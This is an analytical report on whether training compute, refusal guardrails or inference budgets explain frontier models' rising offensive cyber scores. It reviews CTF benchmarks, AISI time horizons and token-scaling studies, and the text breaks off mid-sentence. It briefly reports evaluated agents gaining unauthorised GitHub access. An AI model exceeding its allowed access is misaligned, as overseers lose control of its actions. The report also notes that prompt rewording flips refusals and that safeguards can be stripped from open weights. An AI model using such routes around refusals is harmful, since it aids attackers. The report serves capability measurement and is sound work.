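# What drives the rise in frontier models' offensive cyber capability: training compute, safety guardrails or inference budget

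## The three explanations and what each predicts

Offensive cyber capability is skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AI language models have become much better at this since 2024. Their progress is tracked by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), and the laboratories that build the most advanced, or "frontier", models, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI. One public test is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from professional-level competitions. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that Cybench scores rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025. Most models still scored below 25 percent in late 2024, so most of the rise took about a year.

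There are three competing explanations for the rise in frontier models' offensive cyber capability. Developers put more computation into training each generation. Newer models may refuse fewer of the requests in a hacking test. Testers also now let a model work on a task for much longer before stopping it.

If larger inference budgets explain the rise in scores, models already on the market can do more than their published results suggest, and anyone willing to pay for more inference can use that extra capability. If refusals explain it, stricter refusals would lower the scores. If training compute explains it, neither limiting inference budgets nor tightening refusals will keep the next generation of models from being better at hacking than this one.

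### How testers measure hacking skill

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task. A tester sets up a program or server with a weakness and hides a string of characters, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness can read it. A model solves the task by returning the string, which a script can check. AISI calls its own collection "narrow" cyber tasks because each tests a specific skill, such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. It sorts them into four levels of difficulty.

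Real attacks chain many such steps, and a model that can do each step may still lose track of the overall plan. Testers therefore also build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to find and carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses two: The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside, so completing an attack is better evidence that a model can plan and persist than that it can beat a live security team.

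A time horizon condenses many task results into one length of time. The method appears in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Every narrow task gets a figure for how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. From a model's success rates across the suite, AISI then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, this came to 16 minutes, under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

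A model's score on a cyber test depends partly on its inference budget, meaning the tokens, turns, time or money it may spend on one attempt, and on its scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Testers choose both, and their choices vary. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) draws on about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and its notes show that they were run in very different ways. Many count a single try. For one of its CTF suites, OpenAI runs each exercise 16 times and reports the chance that at least one of 12 tries succeeds. The Cybench scores in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, allow ten tries. Extra tries amount to a larger inference budget, so Cybench scores from different documents aren't necessarily comparable.

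### What "guardrails" covers

There are two kinds of guardrails. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and the resulting behavior is stored in the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. System-level safeguards are added around the finished model and include classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and account restrictions. A provider can switch these safeguards off for individual customers without changing the weights.

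In current commercial products, most visible refusals come from the second layer. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of safe and risky security requests, records refusals from each layer separately. Of 5,614 refusals by closed-weight models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private), 5,586 (99.5 percent) came from provider filters or from the provider passing the request to a fallback model. The count shows which layer acted first, but not what the model would have done if the request had reached it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, 863 of 865 refusals were immediate, so there was little opportunity to observe the effect of the model's own training.

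From here on, offensive capability means how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses when nothing blocks it. Available capability is the part of this that a given user can get from the deployed product. A vetted security firm and an anonymous subscriber may use the same model weights but have quite different capabilities available to them.

The claim that "hacking ability depends on guardrails" can mean several things. Available capability depends on guardrails almost by definition, since their purpose is to restrict it. System-level safeguards can't affect offensive capability, because its definition excludes them. Refusal training might, because it changes the model's weights. A model trained to avoid exploits could become worse at writing them even when it tries, and the training can't simply be switched off. Developers avoid this problem by keeping helpful-only models, which are trained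 without refusals, for internal testing.

Outside testers don't always get a helpful-only variant of a model. Agents in an AISI evaluation gained unauthorised access to GitHub, the code-hosting site, and AISI's incident report said the models "were not helpful-only variants", according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals to measure their maximum cyber capability in a test of its own, which also ended in a breach, according to Forescout's *When a frontier AI model breaks the law, who is accountable?* Scores from these two set-ups measure different quantities, even if both are labelled "cyber capability".

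Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that filtered training data, safety training and guardrails at the time of use may slow misuse of these models for a while, but that attackers who control the weights can remove these safeguards. For a user who can do so, a model's available capability is nearly the same as its offensive capability.

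### Taking a score apart

A single identity holds these pieces together:

> measured score = average over tasks of (1 − refusal rate) × (chance of solving the task at the given budget, if attempted)

A model's score on *N* tasks is (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *rᵢ*) · *pᵢ(b)*, where *rᵢ* is its refusal rate on task *i* and *pᵢ(b)* is its chance of solving that task with inference budget *b*. Guardrails change *r*. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, in pretraining and afterwards, changes the function *p*. A larger inference budget raises *b* without changing the model. Offensive capability is the average of *pᵢ(b)*, which equals the score when every *rᵢ* is zero.

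In an invented example, Model A refuses 30 percent of the tasks and solves 60 percent of those it attempts, so it scores 0.70 × 0.60 = 42 percent. Its successor, Model B, refuses 5 percent and solves 80 percent of those it attempts, so it scores 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 percent. Part of the 34-point rise comes from fewer refusals, and the rest comes from a higher success rate on attempted tasks.

How much of the gain each change accounts for depends on which is counted first. If refusals fall first, while the solve rate is still 60 percent, the score rises 15 points, and the higher solve rate then adds 19. If the solve rate rises first, while the model still refuses 30 percent of the time, the score rises 14 points, and fewer refusals then add 20. Neither order is more correct, so the usual compromise is to average them. Fewer refusals then account for 17.5 points (0.25 × 0.70) and greater ability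 for 16.5 (0.20 × 0.825). A reader who saw only the rise from 42 to 76 would probably attribute all of it to greater ability.

The split also assumes that the tasks a model refuses are about as hard for it as the ones it attempts. Suppose the test has 100 tasks, and Model A refused 30 and solved 42 of the other 70. Without refusals, it might have solved anywhere from 42 to 72. Model B's range is 76 to 81, so the true gain in offensive capability is between 4 and 39 points. Frequent refusals leave the gain very uncertain, and the only way to resolve that is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

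Real refusals also don't fit the formula neatly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes "soft refusals" on Cybench from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which sometimes offered a general strategy for a task but never took the steps to solve it. A scoring script counts this as a failure, which lowers the apparent *p* when it should raise *r*. Some refusals also come late. In *CyberDualEval*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used 246,873 tokens on average before a refusal ended the run.

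The wording of a request also affects whether a model refuses it, regardless of the model's skill. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that three frontier models all refused a request to search cloud storage for credentials and wipe the logs under one preamble, and all complied under another. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload" drew refusals 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests without them. A tester who rewrites the prompts between two generations of models can therefore change the score without any further training. Repeated attempts can overcome random refusals, since a model that declines at random 30 percent of the time will almost never decline twelve times in a row, but they don't help with a kind of task the model always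 declines.

Even so, the identity explains how models that differ widely in both skill and compliance can get similar scores. At one of *CyberDualEval*'s thresholds for separating safe tasks from risky ones, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.2 percent of the safe tasks and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 63.1 percent, although Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of correct compliance in the comparison. Its greater skill made up for its refusals.

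### What each explanation predicts

Telling the explanations apart requires cases where one factor changes and the others stay constant. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its strong form, in which one factor causes nearly all of the rise in capability.

| If the rise comes mainly from | Only the inference budget grows | Only the safeguards loosen | Only training compute grows |
|---|---|---|---|
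| Training compute | Small gain; older models stay well behind newer ones | Small gain | Large gain |
| Guardrails | Small gain | Large gain; older models, once unblocked, score like newer ones | Little change |
| Inference budget | Large gain; older models catch up with newer ones | Small gain | Little change while the budget stays fixed |

Safeguards can loosen at the system level or in the model's refusal training. Switching off a classifier tests only the system-level safeguards, because any refusal training stays in place. Testing both requires a helpful-only version of the model or open weights with the refusals removed. If the score doesn't change when a tester turns off the classifier, the tester has ruled out the classifier as the explanation, but refusal training could still be affecting the score.

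Changes in the unexpected direction are even more informative. If a new model refuses more often than its predecessor but scores higher on the same inference budget, fewer refusals can't explain the higher score.

One can accept a weaker form of any of these explanations, and the factors may multiply each other. AISI and Irregular both found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a larger budget raises an old model's score from 30 to 40 percent and a new model's from 50 to 80. Moving from the old model on the small budget to the new model on the large one then adds 50 points. The new model alone adds 20 of them and the larger budget alone adds 10. The remaining 20 appear only when both are present, so they can't be attributed to either factor alone.

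### Why release dates don't help

Most charts of AI hacking skill plot models' scores against their release dates. They show clearly that scores are rising but are nearly useless for explaining why, because the possible causes have all been changing over the same period.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses release date as an input to its forecasts, though it acknowledges that there is no inherent reason a date should influence performance. The date is a proxy for both better algorithms and more training compute. The paper also cites an estimate that the compute of large pretraining runs doubles about every nine months. Two models released eighteen months apart would then differ roughly fourfold in pretraining compute. They would also differ in their training data, their reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), what they refuse and how, the scaffolds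 available to testers, and how many tokens those testers thought it reasonable to pay for.

Plotting capability against compute is of limited help. The compute figures in that forecasting work cover only pretraining, not post-training or inference. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), measures of a model's general capability predicted its results on new tests better than training FLOP did, as one would expect if some developers get much more out of the same amount of compute than others.

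Two further suspects hide behind the release date. One is the content of training. A developer can give a model a great deal of practice at writing exploits, or filter such material out, and hacking skill will move while total compute stays where it was. In the identity this acts on *p*, exactly where training compute acts, so no comparison of refusals or budgets can separate the two. (UK AISI has suggested that cyber skill may be a by-product of general improvement in autonomy, reasoning and coding.)

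The other possible cause is error in the scoring. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports such an error in its own test, which asked a system to find nine weaknesses planted in a small program. An early version of the marking code read the answers from comments in the program's source, which produced a meaningless score of 100 percent. Errors can also lower scores. Epoch AI judged that about 5 percent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical software flaws, have descriptions too vague to work from. The creators of another benchmark, ExploitGym, told Epoch that only 60 to 70 percent of their cases allow the required exploit. A model that scores 60 percent on ExploitGym may therefore be close to the highest possible score.

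Riegler and colleagues' finished experiment also shows that the scaffold can affect results. A small open model with 1.2 billion parameters found all nine weaknesses when it ran inside a pipeline of pattern-matching rules, hand-made test inputs and a crash detector. With the hand-made components removed, the same model triggered none of them and correctly pointed to the vulnerable line for two. The researchers tested one small target and had tuned the pipeline against those same nine bugs, so the 9 out of 9 is weak evidence by itself, but the difference between the two runs is harder to dismiss. They conclude that capability is a property of the model, scaffold and evaluation protocol together. In the identity, *p* therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the budget, and a tester who upgrades the scaffold between model generations will record the resulting gain as the new model's.

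### Who argues for what

AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes the case for inference budget. It argues that a model's capability depends on how much compute it may use, and that a score is only a lower bound if more compute would still raise it. It also reports that the budget affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. This is a moderate claim about measurement. AISI writes that the doubling rate is "partly" a consequence of the budget, and does not claim that newer models are merely older ones with larger budgets.

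A similar argument has come up over real software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their code. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were then 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI notes that Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the spike may reflect a surge in spending on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased, and the lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited code library, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools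 had. Epoch accepts this doubt about *finding* vulnerabilities but regards Mythos Preview as a clear advance in *exploiting* them, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also identifies the main dispute as whether older models could have done the same.

Many people think training compute matters, but few argue that it alone explains the rise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes progress in general-purpose AI largely to better algorithms, more and better data, and more training compute, but it doesn't rank the three or single out cyber. The most direct evidence on model size comes from very small models. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026), models with fewer than 300 million parameters failed at essentially every malicious-coding task, even when the prompts were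 changed. In Lua, a programming language with comparatively little training data, only the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced working code consistently. Some minimum size is evidently necessary, but these results provide little evidence about why one frontier model is more capable than another.

Among the more capable models, larger size doesn't always mean greater skill. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* found that o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, performed best, and suggests this is because reinforcement learning is cheaper and faster on small models. This is evidence against parameter count as the driver, but not against training compute, which includes the compute spent on reinforcement learning.

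The third explanation, in its strong form, is that offensive capability has stayed about level and scores rose because models stopped refusing. Nobody appears to have defended this claim. The closest published statement is in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), which says that Mythos "has fewer guardrails than previous models" and so allows instructions that earlier models would not act on. The statement follows remarks by Anthony Grieco, a security executive at Cisco, and it's unclear whether it is his or the reporter's. It concerns what users can get the model to do rather than how capable it is. The same is true of *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology firm WWT, which describes a frontier model without its refusals as an extraordinarily capable attacker.

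The strongest version of the guardrails explanation is that earlier models had more skill than their scores showed, because they refused some tasks outright and only partly completed others. Developers have since reduced those refusals, at least for testers and vetted customers, so part of the measured rise would reflect skill that earlier models already had. This is plausible, and there is some support for it in soft refusals, the effect of trigger words and OpenAI's lowering of refusals for its own tests.

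Changes in refusals alone can hardly explain a rise as large as Cybench's, from 10 to 82 percent. If underlying ability had never changed, the models of early 2024 would have had to refuse at least 72 percent of the tasks, or 88 percent if they refused easy and hard tasks at the same rate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found refusal rates between 6.6 and 19.5 percent, depending on the model, across 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition. Those requests differed from Cybench's tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is very wide. Five models in *CyberDualEval* did refuse every proof-of-concept phase, where the task is to show that an attack works, but they are recent products, and this explanation requires high refusal rates in early 2024.

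Guardrails also seem to be tightening, which is awkward for the claim. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* complains on behalf of defenders that guardrails become more restrictive as models get better at hacking. Talos has a stake in this complaint because it belongs to a security vendor and writes for customers who find refusals a nuisance. AISI has no such stake, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. That figure covers only certain categories of malicious request, which AISI's summary doesn't name, so it may not apply to hacking.

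## UK AISI's time-horizon series: successive models under one token limit

AISI's time-horizon series also plots scores against release dates, but it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, so a rise along the series can't come from a larger inference budget. The models run in a simple scaffold. AISI acknowledges that both choices lower the scores, but accepts this because they keep horizons measurable and comparable between models.

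### From success rates to a doubling time

For each narrow task, AISI has the share of attempts in which a model succeeded and the time a human expert would need. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and AISI fits a curve to that decline. In its July 2026 post on test-time compute, AISI describes this as a penalised logistic fit. A logistic curve usually takes this form:

> ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *k* · log₂ *t*

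Here *p* is the model's chance of solving a task that takes an expert *t* minutes. The number *a* reflects the model's overall skill, and *k* sets how steeply *p* falls with each doubling of task length. The penalty keeps the fit from choosing extreme values when a model has almost no failures. The 80 percent horizon is the *t* at which *p* equals 0.8.

In an invented example, a model solves 94 percent of 5-minute tasks, 80 percent of 20-minute tasks and 50 percent of 80-minute tasks. These points lie on one logistic curve. The model's 80 percent horizon is 20 minutes and its 50 percent horizon is 80 minutes. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take humans, and the model may take much more or less time.

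AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the models that were the most capable of their time. If the horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *D* months, it reaches *H* × 2^(*m*/*D*) after *m* months. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 if the doubling time is 8 months and 5.9 if it is 4.7 months.

### Eight months, then 4.7

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50 and 80 percent reliability. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publicised the figure that December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80 percent horizon, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering)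 appeared. At that rate the horizon grew about ninefold in fifteen months.

Part of the drop in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months may come from the choice of starting date. AISI's post gives the start of the February window but not of the November one. In a separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, the estimate depended heavily on the starting year. The doubling time was 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

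The series also contains few models, so a single unusual one could distort the trend. When AISI left out individual models, its February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. The trend before April 2026 therefore doesn't depend on any one model.

Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both the 8-month and 4.7-month trend lines. AISI wrote in May that it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In a later analysis of open-weight models, AISI called them some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

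AISI hasn't settled the question since. Its July post repeated the 4.7-month figure, and none of its blog titles from then until late October announces a new time-horizon estimate. In December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network, in every run they completed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the rate of progress since April "striking" and saying it sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

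That result can't extend the series, however, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the series' token cap, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### Where the suite runs out of hard tasks

Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

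A horizon marks where a model's success starts to fall, so it is hard to estimate for a model that hardly ever fails. AISI resampled its tasks and runs 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, and the upper error bars for these two models are very large. The vertical scale of AISI's chart runs from 6 minutes to 4 days, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Everything above 12 hours is extrapolation. There is good evidence that both models beat the old trend, but the size of the gap is mostly a guess.

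AISI's July post puts the current frontier's time horizon at roughly 2 hours under the 2.5-million-token cap, which seems much too low for a model that solves every task of eight hours or more. AISI doesn't explain the difference. The 2 hours may be a point on the fitted trend line, which runs below the newest models, or the penalty in the fit may lower the estimate. Either way, it would be unwise to quote a single horizon for Mythos Preview.

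Only some errors in the estimated human completion times affect the trend. If every task really takes experts half as long as AISI assumes, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. If the estimates are too high mainly for the long tasks, for which AISI has the fewest human baselines, recent models' horizons are overstated and the trend looks too steep.

Time horizons depend on the tasks and on how testers time them, so levels from different suites aren't comparable. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reports a 50 percent horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025, based on single attempts on five benchmarks. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, was 16 minutes at the stricter 80 percent success rate. Peters's doubling time of roughly 5 months is much closer to AISI's.

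### What the fixed cap rules out

If the rise came almost entirely from larger inference budgets, the time horizon would change little under a fixed token limit. AISI kept the limit fixed and the horizon grew about ninefold, so larger budgets don't explain the growth in this series. They may still have inflated the gains in other comparisons where testers gave newer models more tokens.

A defender of the inference-budget explanation could reply that the token limit doesn't control for how efficiently each model uses its tokens. If a new model needs 2 million tokens for a task that took its predecessor 4 million, only the new model succeeds under a limit between those figures, although both could do the task with enough tokens.

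The cap of 2.5 million tokens probably limits the models' results to some extent. Across its cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a human needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions. The cap should therefore start to limit models on tasks of around an hour, and a model can complete much longer tasks only if it uses unusually few tokens. Mythos Preview's results on the eight-hour tasks suggest that it does, or that experts would finish those tasks faster than AISI estimates.

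McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tried to separate economy from other kinds of improvement. They used results from ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The researchers measured three things:

- **Reach:** the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its attempts.
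- **Reliability:** how often it solves the tasks within its reach.
- **Efficiency:** how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

Newer models did better on all three. The efficiency gain on cyber tasks was one of the two largest across the six benchmarks analysed, and it held up when the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve. Reach also improved, most on the harder tasks. Newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't reliably solve with twenty times the tokens that the time-horizon series allows, so token efficiency can't fully explain the improvement.

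The cyber results come from earlier AISI tests, not the paper's own controlled experiment, and those tests let models keep trying after a wrong answer. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that newer models are just faster versions of older ones.

Even if later models use fewer tokens, that wouldn't support the inference-budget explanation. A model that needs fewer tokens has become better at the task through training or a better design, not because a tester allowed it more tokens. In the identity from the previous section, this changes the function *p* and leaves the budget *b* the same. It also changes what the series means, because a time horizon measured under a token limit reflects both skill and token efficiency, and efficiency counts for more as the tasks get longer.

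A fixed token limit doesn't hold computation constant, because a larger model performs more arithmetic for every token it writes. So 2.5 million tokens from a 2026 model may involve much more computation than 2.5 million from a 2024 model. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders can't correct for this. The limit rules out longer attempts as the cause of the rise, but not more computation per token.

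AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite, which the averages hide. It doesn't explain why. Refusals are one possible reason, and the token limit doesn't control for them.

### Refusals in the series

AISI doesn't mention refusals or safeguards in its May post on the time horizons or in the July post that revisits them. It is therefore unclear whether the models ran with their normal safeguards, whether AISI had versions that refuse less, or whether this changed during the series. For the Zero Energy evaluation, Help Net Security reports that AISI did state that the models' safeguards were off.

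The omission matters because an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to refusals. If the invented model from above, whose horizon is 20 minutes, refused 10 percent of tasks regardless of length, it would have to solve 89 percent of the tasks it attempts to succeed on 80 percent of all tasks. It manages that only on tasks of 10 minutes or less, so its horizon would halve. At a refusal rate of 17.5 percent, the horizon would drop to 2.5 minutes.

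If refusals fell from 17.5 percent to zero between two models of equal skill, the measured horizon would grow eightfold, nearly the whole rise from late 2024 to February 2026. Such refusal rates are plausible, since *Defensive Refusal Bias* found rates of 6.6 to 19.5 percent. The real fit wouldn't respond exactly this way, but a fairly small change in refusals could change the measured horizon substantially.

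Refusals affect the 50 percent horizon much less than the 80 percent horizon, so comparing the two provides a check. On the same invented curve, a fall in refusals from 17.5 percent to zero raises the 50 percent horizon by only about half. An eightfold rise would require the earlier model to have refused 44 percent of tasks. If falling refusals had caused the trend, 80 percent horizons should have grown much faster than 50 percent horizons.

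Falling refusals don't seem to explain the growth in AISI's time horizons. AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was 8 months at both success rates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AISI reads both horizons off the same fitted curves. If the fit gives every model a similar slope, the two horizons will rise together whatever the cause. The outside studies don't have that problem. Lyptus reports horizons at 50 percent success, with a budget of 2 million tokens, and finds a doubling time since 2024 only a month longer than AISI's. Peters also used 50 percent. Their tasks and models differ from AISI's, but falling refusals are unlikely to have produced similar growth in measures that respond to them so differently.

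Refusals also can't have held back the models at the top of the series, at least on the longest tasks, because a refused attempt counts as a failure and Mythos Preview had no failures on those six tasks. It is unclear how often the older models refused. The series overstates the growth in skill if they refused more than the newer ones, and understates it if guardrails have tightened over the period.

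The best evidence on whether fewer refusals drove the cyber trend comes from software engineering, where models have little reason to refuse. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software tasks. From METR's results, AISI calculated that the 80 percent horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. That is slightly faster than AISI's cyber trend. If fewer refusals had driven the cyber trend, cyber horizons should have grown faster than software horizons. The two organisations selected slightly different models, and the estimates aren't precise enough to exclude a modest effect from refusals. But the simplest reading is that both trends come from the same general improvement in the models, which fits AISI's suggestion that cyber skill is partly a by-product of better coding, reasoning and autonomy.

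## The Last Ones and the CTF suites: the same models with larger token budgets

AISI's tests with a fixed token limit show that newer models improve even when testers don't give them more tokens. To measure what a larger budget adds, testers need to run the same model with several budgets. Any difference in scores can't come from training, because the weights stay the same.

### Fifty million tokens per attempt

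AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes two such experiments. AISI and Irregular each ran frontier models released through November 2025 on a subset of their own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the limit in its time-horizon series. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of one action and its result.

An agent can use up 50 million tokens quickly because the limit counts input as well as output, and the input at every turn includes the record of past commands and their results. If that record averages 100,000 tokens, the budget allows about 500 turns.

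The record soon outgrows the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The run would then stall, and most of a 50-million-token budget could not be used. Context compaction prevents this by replacing older parts of the record with a short summary. In McFadyen and colleagues' own experiments, the model writes this summary once the record passes 130,000 tokens. Anything it leaves out may be lost, so performance on a long run also depends on how well the model summarizes.

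In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. These budgets are 4.6 doublings apart, so each doubling adds 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would require doubling the budget to 100 million tokens, and a 50 percent success rate would require about 660 million.

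The models solved some of the harder tasks only late in a run. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve them.

Larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. According to AISI, extra budget used to make little difference because models lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

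AISI used the same type of scaffold throughout, but it can't say exactly how much of this comes from the models and how much from the scaffold. The samples are also too small for precise success rates. AISI's post doesn't mention refusals, which could distort comparisons between models. A model that always refuses a fifth of the tasks can't score above 80 percent, and its curve would flatten like that of a less capable model. Refusals can't explain why one model's score rises with its budget, though, because the same safeguards apply at every budget.

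### Reading a curve from one long run

Testers don't need a separate run for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues record when each run first reached its final score, and from this they work out what it would have scored under any smaller limit. For run *i*, with final score *sᵢ* reached after *κᵢ* tokens, the score at budget *t* is

> *Sᵢ(t)* = *sᵢ* if *κᵢ* ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

The cumulative curve is the average over all *N* runs:

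> *S(t)* = (1/*N*) Σ *Sᵢ(t)*

Suppose four of five runs at a task succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The success curve reaches 20 percent at 1 million tokens, 40 percent at 4 million, 60 percent at 12 million and 80 percent at 40 million. It can't fall, because a run that has succeeded still counts as a success at every larger budget.

To see whether a model was still improving when the budget ran out, the researchers measure the growth over the last doubling:

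> *g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the score in percentage points, and dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) converts the gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 57 percent at 25 million tokens and 60 percent at 50 million, *g* is about 10. The researchers count a curve as having levelled off if *g* is below 1.

By this measure, all ten models were still improving on AISI's 71 CTF tasks at 50 million tokens. But each model had 355 runs, five per task, and just two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to push *g* above 1. Some models may therefore have had very little left to gain from more tokens.

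Larger budgets don't help this much on every benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, going from 16 to 30 million tokens, slightly less than a doubling, added only 0.3 points on average. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a budget more than 600 times the usual one also added just 0.3 points. Scores on FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, rose 11.7 points between 1 and 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when a task lets the model search, use tools and check its own work. Hacking fits this description well because an exploit usually either works or visibly fails.

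### What a year of new models added

The oldest of the ten models is OpenAI's o3, and the newest is Mythos Preview, released a year later. The researchers regressed each of the three components (reach, efficiency and reliability) on release date, task difficulty and the interaction between them. They scaled release dates so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart. The coefficient on release date is therefore the estimated change over the year for a task of average difficulty.

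| Component | Coefficient | Newest model compared with the oldest |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | +0.488 | 49 points more likely to solve a task at least twice in five attempts |
| Efficiency | −0.599 | About a quarter as many output tokens per solved task |
| Reliability | +0.218 | Succeeds in 22 points more of its attempts at tasks within its reach |

The efficiency coefficient of −0.599 is a base-10 logarithm, so it means the newest model uses about 25 percent of the tokens that the oldest does. This compares somewhat different sets of tasks, because newer models also solve harder ones. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the coefficient is −0.396, so the newest model needs about 40 percent of the tokens that the oldest does.

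Most of the gain in reach is on hard tasks. The estimated gain is 49 points on a task where the models' typical success rate is average, 68 points where that rate is 25 points below average, and 30 points where it is 25 points above (the interaction coefficient is −0.760, on a scale where higher values mean easier tasks). The pattern is even stronger for reliability, which gains 46 points on the harder task and essentially nothing on the easier one.

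Needing a quarter of the tokens is equivalent to having four times the budget. The older models still could not complete some tasks after a much larger increase, to twenty times the time-horizon limit.

### The Last Ones at up to 100 million tokens

Larger budgets matter in cyber ranges too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the 32 steps of The Last Ones. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed 22. That version was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

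Step counts are a rough measure because some steps are harder than others. A model that gets past one difficult step may then complete several easy ones, so 22 steps against 16 doesn't mean Mythos Preview was 38 percent better.

AISI plots the average number of steps against the tokens used, and the models keep making progress as their budgets grow. The comparison is weakest for the older models:

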